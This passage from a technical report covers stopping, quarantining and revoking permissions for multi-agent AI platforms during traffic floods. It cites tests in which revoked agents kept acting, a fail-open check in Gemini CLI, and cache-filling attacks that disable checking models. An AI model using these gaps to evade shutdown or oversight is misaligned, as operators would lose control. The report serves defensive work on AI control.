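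A platform therefore needs fences that cover more than one run. It could keep a version number for each user, each tool, each series of experiments and the platform as a whole, and require every action to match all four. After a halt, someone should have to approve new runs in the affected series until the team has found the cause. Any shared service the agents misused should stay closed to them until then.

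Outside confirmation of how OpenAI handled the halt is limited. METR (2026) states that its investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

### Stopping only the affected agents

Halting everything is safe, but operators may hesitate to do it when most of the agents are doing useful work. Airlock, the system that Zhan and colleagues built, stops only the agents that a fault has reached. It records which agent read which piece of data. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock uses these records to find every agent that has used that output, directly or through other agents.

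One test of Airlock shows why stopping the source of an error isn't enough. A planning agent in a smart home produced a schedule with a wrong entry. An assistant read the schedule and began sending wrong commands to a lamp, while a third agent controlled other devices and never used the schedule. Blocking the faulty schedule 15 seconds after the assistant started work still let through 13 wrong lamp commands per run. Blocking all device commands prevented those but also blocked the third agent's 10 correct ones. Airlock stopped every wrong command after the alert and let all 10 correct ones through.

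Airlock has two ways of doing this. The default, full quarantine, pauses every affected agent and blocks its actions. The other calculates the least disruptive set of restrictions that separates the faulty data from every protected action. While the agents keep running, it works in this order:

1. It blocks actions along the edge of the affected area, if necessary more widely than it expects to need.
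2. It waits for every site (a computer or group of agents with its own controller) to confirm, and reads each site's log up to the moment of confirmation.
3. It checks that no path remains from the faulty data to a protected action.
4. It removes the restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary.

If Airlock removed restrictions before reading the logs, it might release an agent that had received the faulty data just before those restrictions took effect.

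Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the built-in controls of A2A and LangGraph on the same workflows. The last column shows the median share of at-risk healthy work that survived without the agents having to redo it.

| Control | Runs with no harmful action after the alert | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
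| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: least disruptive restrictions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

LangGraph had a perfect score, although Khan found that its tools could act after a cancellation. Timing probably explains the difference. Khan cancelled runs while a tool was in the middle of an action, whereas in these workflows almost none of the preventable harmful actions had begun when the alert fired.

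These tests were favourable to Airlock because the alert correctly named the source of the fault, the agents didn't try to evade the controls, and the workflows had only seven agents at three sites. In simulations where the fault didn't spread actively, a simpler rule that blocked the affected agents' protected actions without pausing any agents matched the least disruptive restrictions in 839 of 840 runs. When the fault did spread actively, the simpler rule's share of clean runs was 5.3 percentage points lower. Blocking protected actions alone may provide most of the benefit for many platforms.

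The slowest control messages matter more than the typical ones. In a stress test, sites typically confirmed a command in 37 to 39 milliseconds. In the separate main experiments, the 99th percentile at the busiest site reached 2,299 milliseconds, though Zhan and colleagues had planned for 400. The first preventable lamp command came 7.6 seconds after the alert, so even a message that slow would have arrived in time. But the accounting agent that made more than four calls a second would have made about ten calls while waiting for a message that slow.

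Slow stops also become more common as the number of sites grows. If each site independently has a 1% chance of replying slowly, a stop that needs confirmation from 20 sites will get at least one slow reply 18% of the time. Engineers should therefore measure how long the last site takes to reply on a busy platform and plan for that delay.

The stress test, with 63 agents on two machines, exposed a more serious problem. Every site sent its log to one coordinator, which fell so far behind that logs from the 63 sites typically arrived 52 to 91 seconds late. Commands still reached the sites in tens of milliseconds, but the coordinator couldn't yet identify which agents had read the faulty data. Only 1 of 22 runs had no harmful action after the alert, and Airlock couldn't confirm in any run that it had contained the fault. It correctly reported the result as undetermined and kept its restrictions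 in place.

A flood could do the same to any platform that reads agents' logs to choose which ones to stop. The platform should track how far behind those logs are and set a limit, perhaps five seconds. If the delay exceeds that limit, a stop should cover the whole run, because the platform can do that just by changing the version number, without knowing what each agent has read.

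## Revoking permissions and handling checks that give no answer

Stopping a run ends all of its work, but sometimes an operator needs to do less, such as withdraw an agent's access to the payment ledger or disable a stolen credential. The revocation then has to reach every gateway that accepts the permission. Gateways can query a central service each time an agent uses the permission, the platform can send them revocation notices, or it can issue permissions as short leases and refuse to renew them. A flood weakens each method in a different way, and with any of them a gateway may have to act without being able to check whether a permission is still valid.

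### Asking a central service at each use

With central lookups, a revocation takes effect at the agent's next action after the service records it. However, the lookups add a network step to every action, as *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose kill switch works this way, warn that operators hesitate to use a slow kill switch.

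Lookups increase with the agents' activity, so they peak during a flood. If 50,000 agents each act every 20 seconds, they cause 2,500 lookups a second. Suppose the service can answer 5,000 a second, and a fault makes each agent act every 5 seconds, which would require 10,000. Because each agent waits for its answer, the delay levels off at about 5 seconds, but gateways that time out after 2 seconds will abandon most of their lookups. An operator's revocation waits in the same queue unless the platform reserves capacity for it.

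Lookups also let an operator revoke one agent without affecting the others, if each agent has its own identity. In a small trial in *Optional Traps* (2026), a gateway revoked three agents as soon as they used a planted credential, then denied their 58 later requests while other agents kept their access. Revocation didn't end the load, since the revoked agents sent about 19 more requests each on average, so a gateway must be able to refuse requests with little computation. In another test, the gateway revoked a legitimate agent that had the correct key but used the planted one instead. Operators therefore need a quick way to reverse automatic revocations.

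### Sending out revocation notices

Revocation notices cause almost no traffic until somebody revokes a permission. A platform with 20 gateways then sends 20 messages per revocation, instead of answering thousands of lookups every second. But a gateway that doesn't receive the notice keeps accepting the revoked permission, and the sender may not detect the failure.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when a receiver gets a revocation notice but cannot pass it on. They built a system with two receivers, each of which passes notices to four gateways. They blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways, revoked a permission, and sent 225 calls that used it. The cut-off receiver acknowledged the notice and stored it safely, so the sender's records showed a successful delivery. Its four gateways still let through all 112 calls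 assigned to them, and each of those calls changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and on a second set of machines. When the researchers restored the connection, all eight gateways refused the calls.

The failure rate was 50% because the blocked receiver served half the gateways, so it is not an estimate of how often notices go missing in practice. The researchers blocked the connection outright instead of overloading it, but gateways would also miss a notice if their receiver stored it and then couldn't forward it through a crowded queue.

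A second test used a working agent, which could change its plans after a refusal. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 further calls across 17 runs, and all 31 failed. When the notice stopped at the receiver, the agent made 344 further calls. All of them reached the tools, and 145 changed something.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a revocation is complete only when every gateway on a fixed list has confirmed that it refuses the permission and a separate check of the affected systems has found no later changes. This check covers only the calls and the period that someone chose to monitor. Processing the confirmations also takes time, and their monitoring program took 3.8 seconds to save those from 1,024 gateways one at a time.

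Repairing lost notices takes more messages as delivery gets worse, so on a flooded platform it would add the most traffic when there is least room for it. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways, Liu and colleagues compared this kind of repair with having gateways regularly read a shared log. With a fifth of the notices suppressed, repair let through 0.9 revoked calls per gateway and used 8 messages, compared with 50.5 calls and 6 messages for the log. With half suppressed, repair let through 1.7 calls per gateway but needed 9.5 messages, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set beforehand.

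Delegation makes revocations harder to deliver, because some credentials let an agent pass a narrower copy to another agent without contacting the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, describes revocation in such systems as largely unsolved, because there is no clear way to pass the decision down a chain of copies. It suggests the foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending security notices between organisations, as part of a solution. Liu and colleagues sent their notices through software that uses this framework, and the gap appeared after the framework had transmitted them.

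### Letting short leases lapse

A lease reverses the burden of proof. The agent has to keep renewing its permission, and a gateway refuses the agent once the lease has lapsed, even if no notice ever arrives. If agents renew halfway through each lease, then

renewals per second = number of agents ÷ half the lease length

Agents renew halfway through each lease, so 50,000 agents with 60-second leases make 50,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 1,667 renewals a second. Ten-minute leases need only 167, but an agent that renewed just before the revocation keeps its authority for up to ten minutes. At any moment, leases have between half and all of their length left, or three-quarters on average. The table also shows how many actions a run with 73 agents would take after a revocation if each agent acts every 20 seconds.

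| Lease | Renewals a second | Longest authority after revocation | Average | Actions by 73 agents | Outage that healthy agents survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 1,667 | 60 seconds | 45 seconds | 164 | 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 333 | 5 minutes | 3¾ minutes | 821 | 2½ minutes |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 10 minutes | 7½ minutes | 1,643 | 5 minutes |

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* suggests five minutes as a possible lifetime. The login service in the earlier reconnection example, which its operators plan to run at 350 requests a second, could barely support that. Sixty-second leases would need almost five such services.

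The last column shows the main weakness of short leases in a flood. If renewals are delayed for longer than half a lease, healthy agents begin to lose their permissions. If the delay lasts a whole lease, all 50,000 have to renew at once when the service returns. AWS had this problem on a larger scale with its server leases. A longer lease makes these problems less likely but lets a revoked agent keep its permissions for longer.

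The revocation also has to reach the renewal service before the agent's next renewal. If the operator's request waits behind thousands of renewals, the agent can obtain another full lease first. Gateways need accurate clocks, because a clock that is 30 seconds behind extends a 60-second lease to 90 seconds.

A time limit doesn't restrict a fast agent much. The runaway accounting agent made more than four calls a second, so it could have made over 240 during a 60-second lease. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends limiting the number of operations instead, which caps the damage even if the revocation arrives late. The gateways have to share one count, or an agent permitted 20 operations could perform 400 across 20 gateways.

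Leases can also apply to agents. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum lifetime for each agent, so that sub-agents shut down if their parent stops and the shutdown order never reaches them.

A platform can combine the methods. With ten-minute leases, a revoked permission lasts at most ten minutes, and notices usually end it within seconds. The gateway can then make central lookups only for irreversible actions. If one action in 50 is irreversible, the 50,000 agents cause 50 lookups a second instead of 2,500, and lookups and renewals together total about 217 requests a second.

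### What happened with web certificates

Web browsers have long had the same problem. A website proves its identity with a certificate. The issuer may have to revoke it, for instance after a thief copies the site's private key. A browser can check with a server whether a certificate is still valid, but the server may not respond.

*F-PKI* (2021) explains that when a revocation check got no answer, browsers often assumed the certificate had not been revoked. It cites the security engineer Adam Langley, who compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The check normally works, but an attacker who can use a stolen key may also be able to block the query. An overloaded server would have the same effect without an attacker.

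A browser could instead refuse to connect when it gets no answer. *F-PKI* notes that the servers answering these queries must then be highly available, because one failed server would cut people off from legitimate sites. According to *Security of Alerting Authorities in the WWW* (2020), checking for revocation also took more resources than any other part of checking a certificate, and many browsers did it inadequately or not at all. Browser makers and issuers therefore negotiated shorter certificate lifetimes. By 2020, all certificates from the free issuer Let's Encrypt were valid for 90 days.

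Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the harm from a revocation check that is never answered. An agent platform can also make permissions expire, but they would need much shorter lifetimes than a 90-day certificate because an agent can do serious damage in a minute. They would therefore need renewing far more often.

Websites can also fetch a recent signed statement of their certificate's status and pass it to the browser, a practice called stapling. Similarly, an agent can present with each action a signed statement of its permission status from the last minute, so the gateway doesn't have to look up that status during the flood.

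### Why a revoked token doesn't prove that authority has ended

Even a perfect revocation only stops new uses of a permission. Work that the agent has already handed to another service may no longer need that permission. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case where an operator receives three reassuring signs and the work still goes ahead.

Suppose an agent that pays suppliers has put a message in a payment provider's queue, and the provider has reserved the money. The operator cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's token, and sees that the agent's process has exited. A worker at the provider can still pick up the message and make the payment. The acknowledgement proves only that the provider accepted the request to cancel, and the exit proves only that one process has ended. Revoking the token prevents further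 use of it, but the queue accepted the message earlier and may never check the token again.

Shutting down that worker might stop the payment, but it could also stop legitimate work that another customer authorised. Zhu and Wang therefore want to establish something narrower than "everything has stopped", namely that one original grant of authority can no longer cause any protected action. They call that grant a root. Their protocol has six steps:

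1. The platform permanently retires the current version of the root and refuses to issue or delegate anything more under it. It also fixes the list of services, queues and messages that the proof has to cover.
2. It finds the credentials, tasks, timers, messages and reservations that depend on the retired version. Work that another valid root independently permits may switch to that root. Work that needs both roots has to end.
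3. Each provider installs a fence that rejects actions under the old version, and issues a receipt for every such action it accepted before the fence was in place.
4. The platform matches every message between services with exactly one recorded outcome: accepted, refused or expired.
5. Each provider signs a report of what it found.
6. The platform combines the reports into a verdict.

Without the fourth step, two services could correctly report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them.

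The verdict is "quiescent" if the evidence is complete and the old root can cause no further protected action. It is "not quiescent" if the verifier finds something still active, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting longer never changes either of these two verdicts to "quiescent". During a flood, late reports would keep the verdict indeterminate, and a dashboard should then show "unknown" rather than "stopped".

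Zhu and Wang tested their program on 17 cases, each with an expected outcome fixed in advance.

| Case | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | The late action took effect |
| Root retired, no fence | 1 | Not quiescent; the late action took effect |
| Root retired and fence installed | 2 | Quiescent; the fence rejected the action |
| Restart, or a process with old data | 2 | Quiescent; the fence rejected the action |
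| Work switched to another valid root | 1 | Quiescent; the work continued |
| Actions accepted before the fence | 1 | Quiescent; both actions had receipts |
| Unfinished work, or a message in transit | 2 | Not quiescent |
| Service that can't be inspected, or missing fence | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Repeated request for a certificate | 1 | Same certificate returned; altered requests refused |
| Work that needs two roots but presents one | 1 | Refused |
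| Report naming an unregistered message | 1 | Refused |
| Attempt to reopen a finished message | 1 | Refused |

The first three rows are the most useful comparison because in each case a worker had already scheduled the action before anyone intervened. Neither cancelling the task nor retiring the root stopped the action. It failed only when there was a fence at the point where it would take effect.

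All 17 outcomes matched the expected ones. A separately written checker confirmed them and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified. These results show that the program follows its own rules, but they provide little evidence about how it would work with real providers, because the tests used a local file, harmless records instead of payments, and no network. Zhu and Wang make no claims about how quickly the protocol reaches a verdict.

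The hardest requirement in practice is that every provider must list the work it holds, or at least block it. Many may support neither, and the verdict for those providers stays indeterminate. A "quiescent" verdict doesn't reverse payments made before the fence or cover unlisted routes to the payment system. A platform that can't implement the whole protocol can still adopt the three verdicts and keep a list of services that may hold unfinished work.

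### Failing open and failing closed

Permission lookups and safety checks go unanswered when a platform is busy enough. The program that sent the request must then either allow the action (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed).

On the example platform with 100 slots, safety checks start missing their ten-second deadline 25 seconds into a five-minute flood and keep missing it until about three minutes after the flood ends. At four checks a second, about 1,800 actions get no answer in time. If the platform fails open, it carries out all of them unchecked, and if it fails closed, it refuses them all and ordinary users have an outage of more than seven minutes.

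Developers sometimes write checks that fail open without intending to. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes an optional policy check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the code returns "allow". Two later safeguards would refuse the call if the check reported an error, but they receive an ordinary approval instead. A flood that exhausts the model quota would therefore disable all three. The code has to pass on "no answer" as a separate result so that the last safeguard before the action can apply the right rule.

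Oswal and Cadeddu argue that a control should refuse an action when its check gives no answer, because the guarantees of a control that fails open hold only when nothing is wrong. They accept that an outage of the control service then stops every agent that depends on it, so the service must be as reliable as the most critical work it governs. If it is unavailable for 0.1% of a month, those agents stop for about 43 minutes. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that keeps confidential data out of prompts to coding agents, blocks a prompt when its check takes more than 10 seconds, on the grounds that a wrongly blocked prompt inconveniences a developer, while leaked data can't be recovered.

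The argument against refusal is that some work can't safely wait. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots, makes refusal the default but warns that this may cause failures in time-critical operations. Refusal can also leave an office agent's work half done, for example if the agent has cancelled an old order and then can't place the new one.

Refusing everything also lets an attacker turn a small overload into a complete outage. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway that denies every tool call when its checking model is unavailable, including when that model runs out of key-value cache. The attacks by Zhou and colleagues filled up to 74% of such a cache. If the agents and the checking model share a server, a somewhat larger attack could stop all tool use.

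The harm from a wrong decision depends on the action and on why the check failed. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and loses $5,000. Letting a payment through unchecked costs $5 on average, which may be less than the cost of delaying it. But if an attacker caused the flood to disable the check, one payment in ten might be fraudulent, and the average cost would be $500. Normal error rates are therefore a poor basis for deciding to fail open.

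### Different rules for different actions

*CAGE-1* (2026) lists options between allowing and refusing an action, such as passing the decision to a person, quarantining the work, or narrowing the action. For example, an agent that can't get a payment checked could still prepare it as a draft. Liu and colleagues don't recommend one response for every case, and most platforms need several.

| Action | When its check gives no answer | Condition |
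|---|---|---|
| Read data the run already has permission to see | Allow, and record as unchecked | The data stays inside the platform |
| Change something reversible | Delay and check later | The queue has a limit, and old requests lapse |
| Pay, delete permanently or send a message outside | Refuse | A person may approve it by another route |
| Stop work or revoke a permission | Allow | The gateway can verify the sender by itself |
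| Put unfinished work into a safe state | Allow from a short fixed list | The action meets narrow conditions set in advance |

The last row comes from robotics. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) refuses a robot's ordinary actions whenever a check fails but can authorise a few emergency actions beforehand, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force or asking a person for help. These emergency actions have their own policy, so they don't depend on the failed check. For an office agent, they might include releasing a database lock and saving a record of unfinished steps. They should not include anything that moves money, even to return it.

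A read can leak data if the agent sends what it reads to an outside model provider, and *PolicyGuard* guards against this kind of leak. A platform whose agents send data out this way should fail open only for data it would be willing to expose. A recently verified permission can also cover a read for a short time, in effect giving the agent a lease.

Delayed writes create their own backlog. If two a second accumulate over five minutes, 600 are waiting when checks resume. A pool that can complete four checks a second, but already handles three in normal traffic, needs ten minutes to clear them. The gateway also has to recheck that the run is active and the permission valid, since either may have changed. Reid and colleagues recommend fresh authorisation for every privileged action, particularly after a delay or retry.

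The audit log should have a separate category for actions whose checks gave no answer. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) calls these actions "unevaluated" and points out that counting them as compliant makes a system look more reliable than it is, while counting them as violations makes it look less reliable. The paper also distinguishes blocking an action from letting it run and withholding the result. This difference matters for payments, because withholding the result doesn't return the money.

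### Floods of approval requests

People have even less spare capacity than automatic checks, so they may not be able to take over when those checks fail. Reviewing the 1,800 unanswered actions on the example platform would take 60 hours at two minutes each. If 15 requests arrive every minute, ten reviewers can spend at most 40 seconds on each request without falling behind.

People read less when they have too much to review. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on permission details because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make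 clear what the action would do. A request to run a short script, for example, doesn't show the script's contents.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Over time, they approved a larger share, and the median time before they gave a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The longer delay may reflect a growing backlog and doesn't show that they read more carefully. The agents' code may also have improved, so the rise in approvals alone doesn't prove that reviewers became less careful.

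*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives more direct experimental evidence that approval prompts miss bad actions. Participants who decided at each prompt approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. In the study's initial sample of 94 participants, rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual prompts did. Engineers who write rules like those in the table above should therefore test them on real requests before relying on them. None of these studies observed reviewers during a flood, when the pressure would probably be greater.

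A platform can reduce the number of requests before it adds reviewers. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending people only actions that are irreversible, unusual or likely to have serious effects. If requests still exceed what the reviewers can handle, the platform should slow down or pause less important agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than trust, so a platform shouldn't treat them as a reason to stop asking.

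Approval requests can also go unanswered. If the action is irreversible, the system should treat the request as refused after a fixed time. The agent's program must not then submit the same request again, or the queue will never shrink.

The platform should also group requests by run. If 64 sub-agents ask to send similar emails, a reviewer who sees the requests together can tell at once that something is wrong, which would be harder if they were scattered among ten people. The reviewer can safely refuse the whole group but not approve it, because one harmful email could be hidden among 63 ordinary ones. Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to be able to stop an agent or revoke its access to tools. A reviewer could then halt the run with one decision, and the gateway could discard the run's other requests without anyone reading them.

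## Testing that protective functions work during a flood

Every control described so far can work on a quiet platform and fail on a busy one, so a reviewer needs drill results before accepting a platform. In these drills, engineers flood a test copy of the platform and then try to stop its agents. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues for a similar "stand-down drill" that checks whether agents told to stop have lost access to every system and are no longer doing anything. It adds that the agents must be working as a team during the drill.

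### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Time from stop request to last effect | From the operator's click to the run's last entry in any tool's log | Stopping the clock when the dashboard shows "stopped" |
| Share of actions executed unchecked | Actions that took effect without a completed check ÷ actions that needed one | Leaving out actions whose check timed out |
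| Time for a revocation to take hold | From the operator's request to the last use that any gateway accepted | Testing one gateway |
| Tokens spent after the stop | All tokens the model service produced for the run after the click | Counting only replies that reached an agent |
| Recovery time | From the end of the flood until waits return to normal, provided they stay there for five minutes | Stopping the clock when errors stop |

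The reviewer should require the median and the 99th percentile of each measure at normal load (14 calls a second on the example platform), at twice capacity (40), at five times capacity (100), and during recovery. The median alone can hide a serious problem. *BACGUARD* (2026) tested an access guard for websites that sends difficult cases to a language model. With 300 simultaneous requests, a tenth of them difficult, the median response took 27.7 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile was nearly 2 seconds. Throughput fell from 232 requests a second without the guard to 42 with it.

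Drill results are easier to interpret when testers know how much delay to expect from the design. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a gateway that checked for revocations every 5 seconds took 2.6 seconds on average to refuse a revoked permission, and 5.2 seconds at most, which is about what you would expect from a 5-second interval. If the same gateway took 20 seconds during a drill, the flood would be delaying the revocation.

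A platform that refuses all work would do well on all five measures, so the reviewer also needs to know how much ordinary work it completed.

### Simulated models and tools

A simulated model holds a slot for as long as a real call would, returns scripted replies and counts the tokens a real model would have used. The script determines when an agent loops or starts sub-agents, so engineers can repeat the same flood. Each simulated tool writes to a log when its action would have taken effect, as Khan's probes do. Some of these tools should ignore cancellation, because real ones sometimes do. The test network should block outside connections, so a script that mistakenly calls a real tool gets an error.

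*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes similar tests of Crewroom, Joshi's desktop program for running agents. In one test, Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running, completed its action and held up the agent for 45 seconds. A reviewer who relied on Crewroom's message would have recorded a successful three-second stop. Joshi's stop tests cover each phase of an agent's turn, with 30 repetitions, and use sequence numbers to count what happens after the stop, which avoids errors from clocks that disagree. Some of the tests also use a simulated clock, which lets engineers test long timeouts quickly but can't show how a real queue behaves under load.

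For a drill, engineers can adapt existing software that injects faults into agent systems. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) disturbs model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and records matching traces of normal and faulty runs. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects faults between the agent and its tools, so the agent's code doesn't have to change, and labels each injected response. Both mainly test how agents cope with faults, so engineers have to add the flood and the stop requests.

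Simulations can't replace the earlier tests of whether a real provider stops generating when a connection closes.

### Test clients that wait for replies

Suppose engineers want to test the example platform at twice its capacity, so they run 200 test clients against its 100 slots. Each client sends a new call as soon as it gets a reply. The platform completes only 20 calls a second, so each client gets a reply every 200 ÷ 20 = 10 seconds, 5 of which it spends waiting for a slot. The wait stays at 5 seconds however long the test lasts.

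If 40 calls arrive every second, whether or not earlier calls have been answered, the backlog grows by 20 calls a second. After five minutes, 6,000 calls are waiting, and a new call waits 300 seconds. The test with 200 clients understated this wait by a factor of 60, and safety checks with a ten-second deadline would have passed that test.

Schroeder and colleagues found the same effect on real servers. For a web server under equal load, response times were orders of magnitude longer when requests arrived independently than when each client waited for a response before sending its next request. When job lengths varied widely, even 1,000 waiting clients did not closely reproduce the response times seen with independent arrivals. Brooker simulated a server with occasional slow requests and got a 99th-percentile response time below 1 millisecond with one waiting client and above 25 milliseconds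 with independent arrivals.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) reports a load test of PayPal's model gateway. At about 2,260 requests a second, the gateway added a median delay of 4 milliseconds and a 99th-percentile delay of 11 milliseconds, and no request failed. This is good evidence that a healthy gateway adds little delay, but a reviewer can't use it to predict what happens in a flood, because the test clients waited for each reply and then paused for up to a second, and the simulated model service always took 110 milliseconds to respond. The researchers make no claim about how the gateway behaves near its limit.

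In real agent traffic, runs start independently, but each agent then waits for its own replies, a pattern Schroeder and colleagues call partly open. A drill should reproduce this by starting runs at a fixed rate, however many are unfinished, and letting each agent wait for its replies. Schroeder and colleagues found that a partly open system behaves much like a closed one when each visitor makes ten or more requests, as many agent runs do. That finding doesn't justify a closed test here, because it comes from servers with spare capacity. Above capacity, runs arrive faster than the platform can finish them, and the backlog keeps growing.

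The test program also needs enough clients to keep up that rate. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) sent five requests a second to model servers, using up to 300 workers. If each worker waits for its reply, the test can sustain five requests a second only while replies take less than 60 seconds (300 ÷ 5). On the example platform at five times capacity, the wait reaches 20 minutes after five minutes of flooding. Sending 100 independent calls a second would then need about 120,000 clients if each waited for its reply, so the test program has to send new calls without waiting for earlier replies.

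### Slow requests that the test never sends

A test client that waits for each reply before sending the next request can also leave long delays out of its results. Suppose a client is scheduled to send one stop request every second for ten minutes. Replies normally take 0.1 seconds, but the stop service freezes for one minute. The client sends one request at the start of the freeze, waits 60 seconds for the reply, and never sends the other 59 requests due in that minute, which would have waited 59 seconds, 58 seconds and so on.

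| | Requests the client sent | All requests that were due |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 541 | 600 |
| Average time | 0.2 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| 99th percentile | 0.1 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Slower than 10 seconds | 0.2% | 8% |

Tene named this error in *Coordinated Omission* (2013). He found it in a test of logging software in which a thread recorded 5 million calls, about one every millisecond. Ten of the calls took 536 milliseconds each, which kept about 5,350 other slow results from being recorded.

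To avoid the error, Guindon (2024) says to send requests at a constant rate and time each one from the moment it was due. Some programs instead estimate the missing results afterwards. Martin Thompson pointed out in the same discussion that this is still too optimistic, because the missing requests would have added to the load. Requests that never get a reply also have to count as failures in the results.

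### Six drills

In each drill, engineers stop a run, revoke a permission and compare the audit log with the tools' own logs. The operator should start logged out. Engineers should run the drills separately before combining them, so they can tell which fault caused a failure.

| Drill | How to create it | How a faulty platform could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Looping tool | A simulated tool always replies that it needs another call | A limit stops one agent, and nobody checks whether its parent starts another |
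| Wide fan-out | Scripted replies start several layers of sub-agents | The test checks only agents that existed before the stop |
| Mass reconnection | Close every agent's connection at once | The test network has fewer agents than the real one |
| Exhausted spending account | The simulated provider refuses every call charged to the agents' account | In the test, safety checks use a separate account that they lack in production |
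| Slow login service | Delay every login reply by 30 seconds | Saved logins hide the delay |
| Surge of safety checks | Scripted replies propose ten actions at once | The reviewer looks only at the median |

In *AgentWall* (2026), a tool limited to 30 calls a minute received 35, and the control refused the last five. This is a useful basic test of the counter, but a looping-tool drill also has to check whether the limit holds across a run with many agents.

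In December 2024, OpenAI's login system lost contact with the service that looks up network addresses. According to OpenAI, requests stalled for 30 seconds before the system used a saved address, and 45% of API requests ended in errors that looked as if the callers had cancelled. An agent platform that recorded such errors as cancellations could count runs as stopped when nobody had stopped them. The slow-login drill should therefore delay logins, because switching the login service off would produce different errors.

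The delay also has to outlast any saved login or address. OpenAI reported that in another outage, saved addresses kept services working at first and then expired over 20 minutes, which delayed discovery of the fault, so a ten-minute drill could have missed it. Each test client needs its own credential. PayPal's test clients shared one, so the gateway could answer their authentication requests from memory.

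Drills should include the people who decide whether to stop a run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new procedures in which monitoring tools have 30 minutes to raise an alert. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the run. The runaway accounting agent did its damage in less than the hour these procedures allow. Engineers should therefore also record the time from the first sign of trouble to the stop request.

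According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI aims to make shutdowns for severe problems fully automatic. Automatic stops need separate drills because they can fail. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* describes one that failed at OpenAI in September 2026, so engineers had to stop a training run by hand about two and a half hours later.

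OpenAI also says it holds preparedness exercises in which teams discuss possible scenarios, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Teams can learn from these discussions that nobody knows who may order a shutdown, but not that a queue is slow.

### A complete drill on the example platform

This drill tests a wide fan-out. With the slots split as before (60 for agents, 35 for safety checks and 5 for stop requests), agents can make 12 calls a second. Ordinary agent work needs 10 of these, including one from runs that a mailbox starts. All thresholds and readings are invented for illustration.

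1. **Ten minutes before the flood.** The engineers write down the thresholds and measure ordinary traffic. They switch off the limit on live agents, which would otherwise end the flood before it tested the stop path.
2. **Minute 0.** A script makes the mailbox start a run every 8.6 seconds. Each run has 73 agents that make ten model calls each, or 730 calls in all. This adds about 85 calls a second and brings demand to about five times capacity. Every second reply asks to send a simulated email, which needs a safety check.
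3. **Minutes 0 to 5.** A separate program starts small probe runs, whose tool writes to a log ten times a second without calling a model. The program stops one probe run and revokes one test permission every second, which gives 300 measurements of each.
4. **Minute 5.** An operator logs in and stops everything the mailbox started by changing the mailbox's version number. The script tries to start new runs for another minute, and the platform has to refuse them.
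5. **Minutes 5 to 15.** At the stop, 900 ordinary calls are waiting. Without the mailbox, ordinary work needs 9 of the 12 calls a second, so the backlog clears at 3 a second and takes five minutes. Waits then have to stay normal for another five.
6. **Minutes 15 to 30.** The mailbox restarts with normal runs of 12 calls each. It starts one every 48 seconds, then every 24 and finally every 12, which is its usual rate. Each stage lasts five minutes, and the next begins only if 99% of calls wait less than 5 seconds. During the restart, the engineers release an email request that they had held back from a stopped run, and the gateway has to refuse it.

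| Measure | Illustrative threshold | Example reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's login | Within 10 seconds | 4 seconds | Pass |
| Stop request to last effect, probe runs | Median within 1 second, 99th percentile within 5 | 0.6 and 3.8 seconds | Pass |
| Mailbox stop to last simulated email | Within 5 seconds | 2.9 seconds | Pass |
| Emails sent unchecked | None | None | Pass |
| Revocation, test permissions | Median within 3 seconds, 99th percentile within 10 | 2.4 and 6.1 seconds | Pass |
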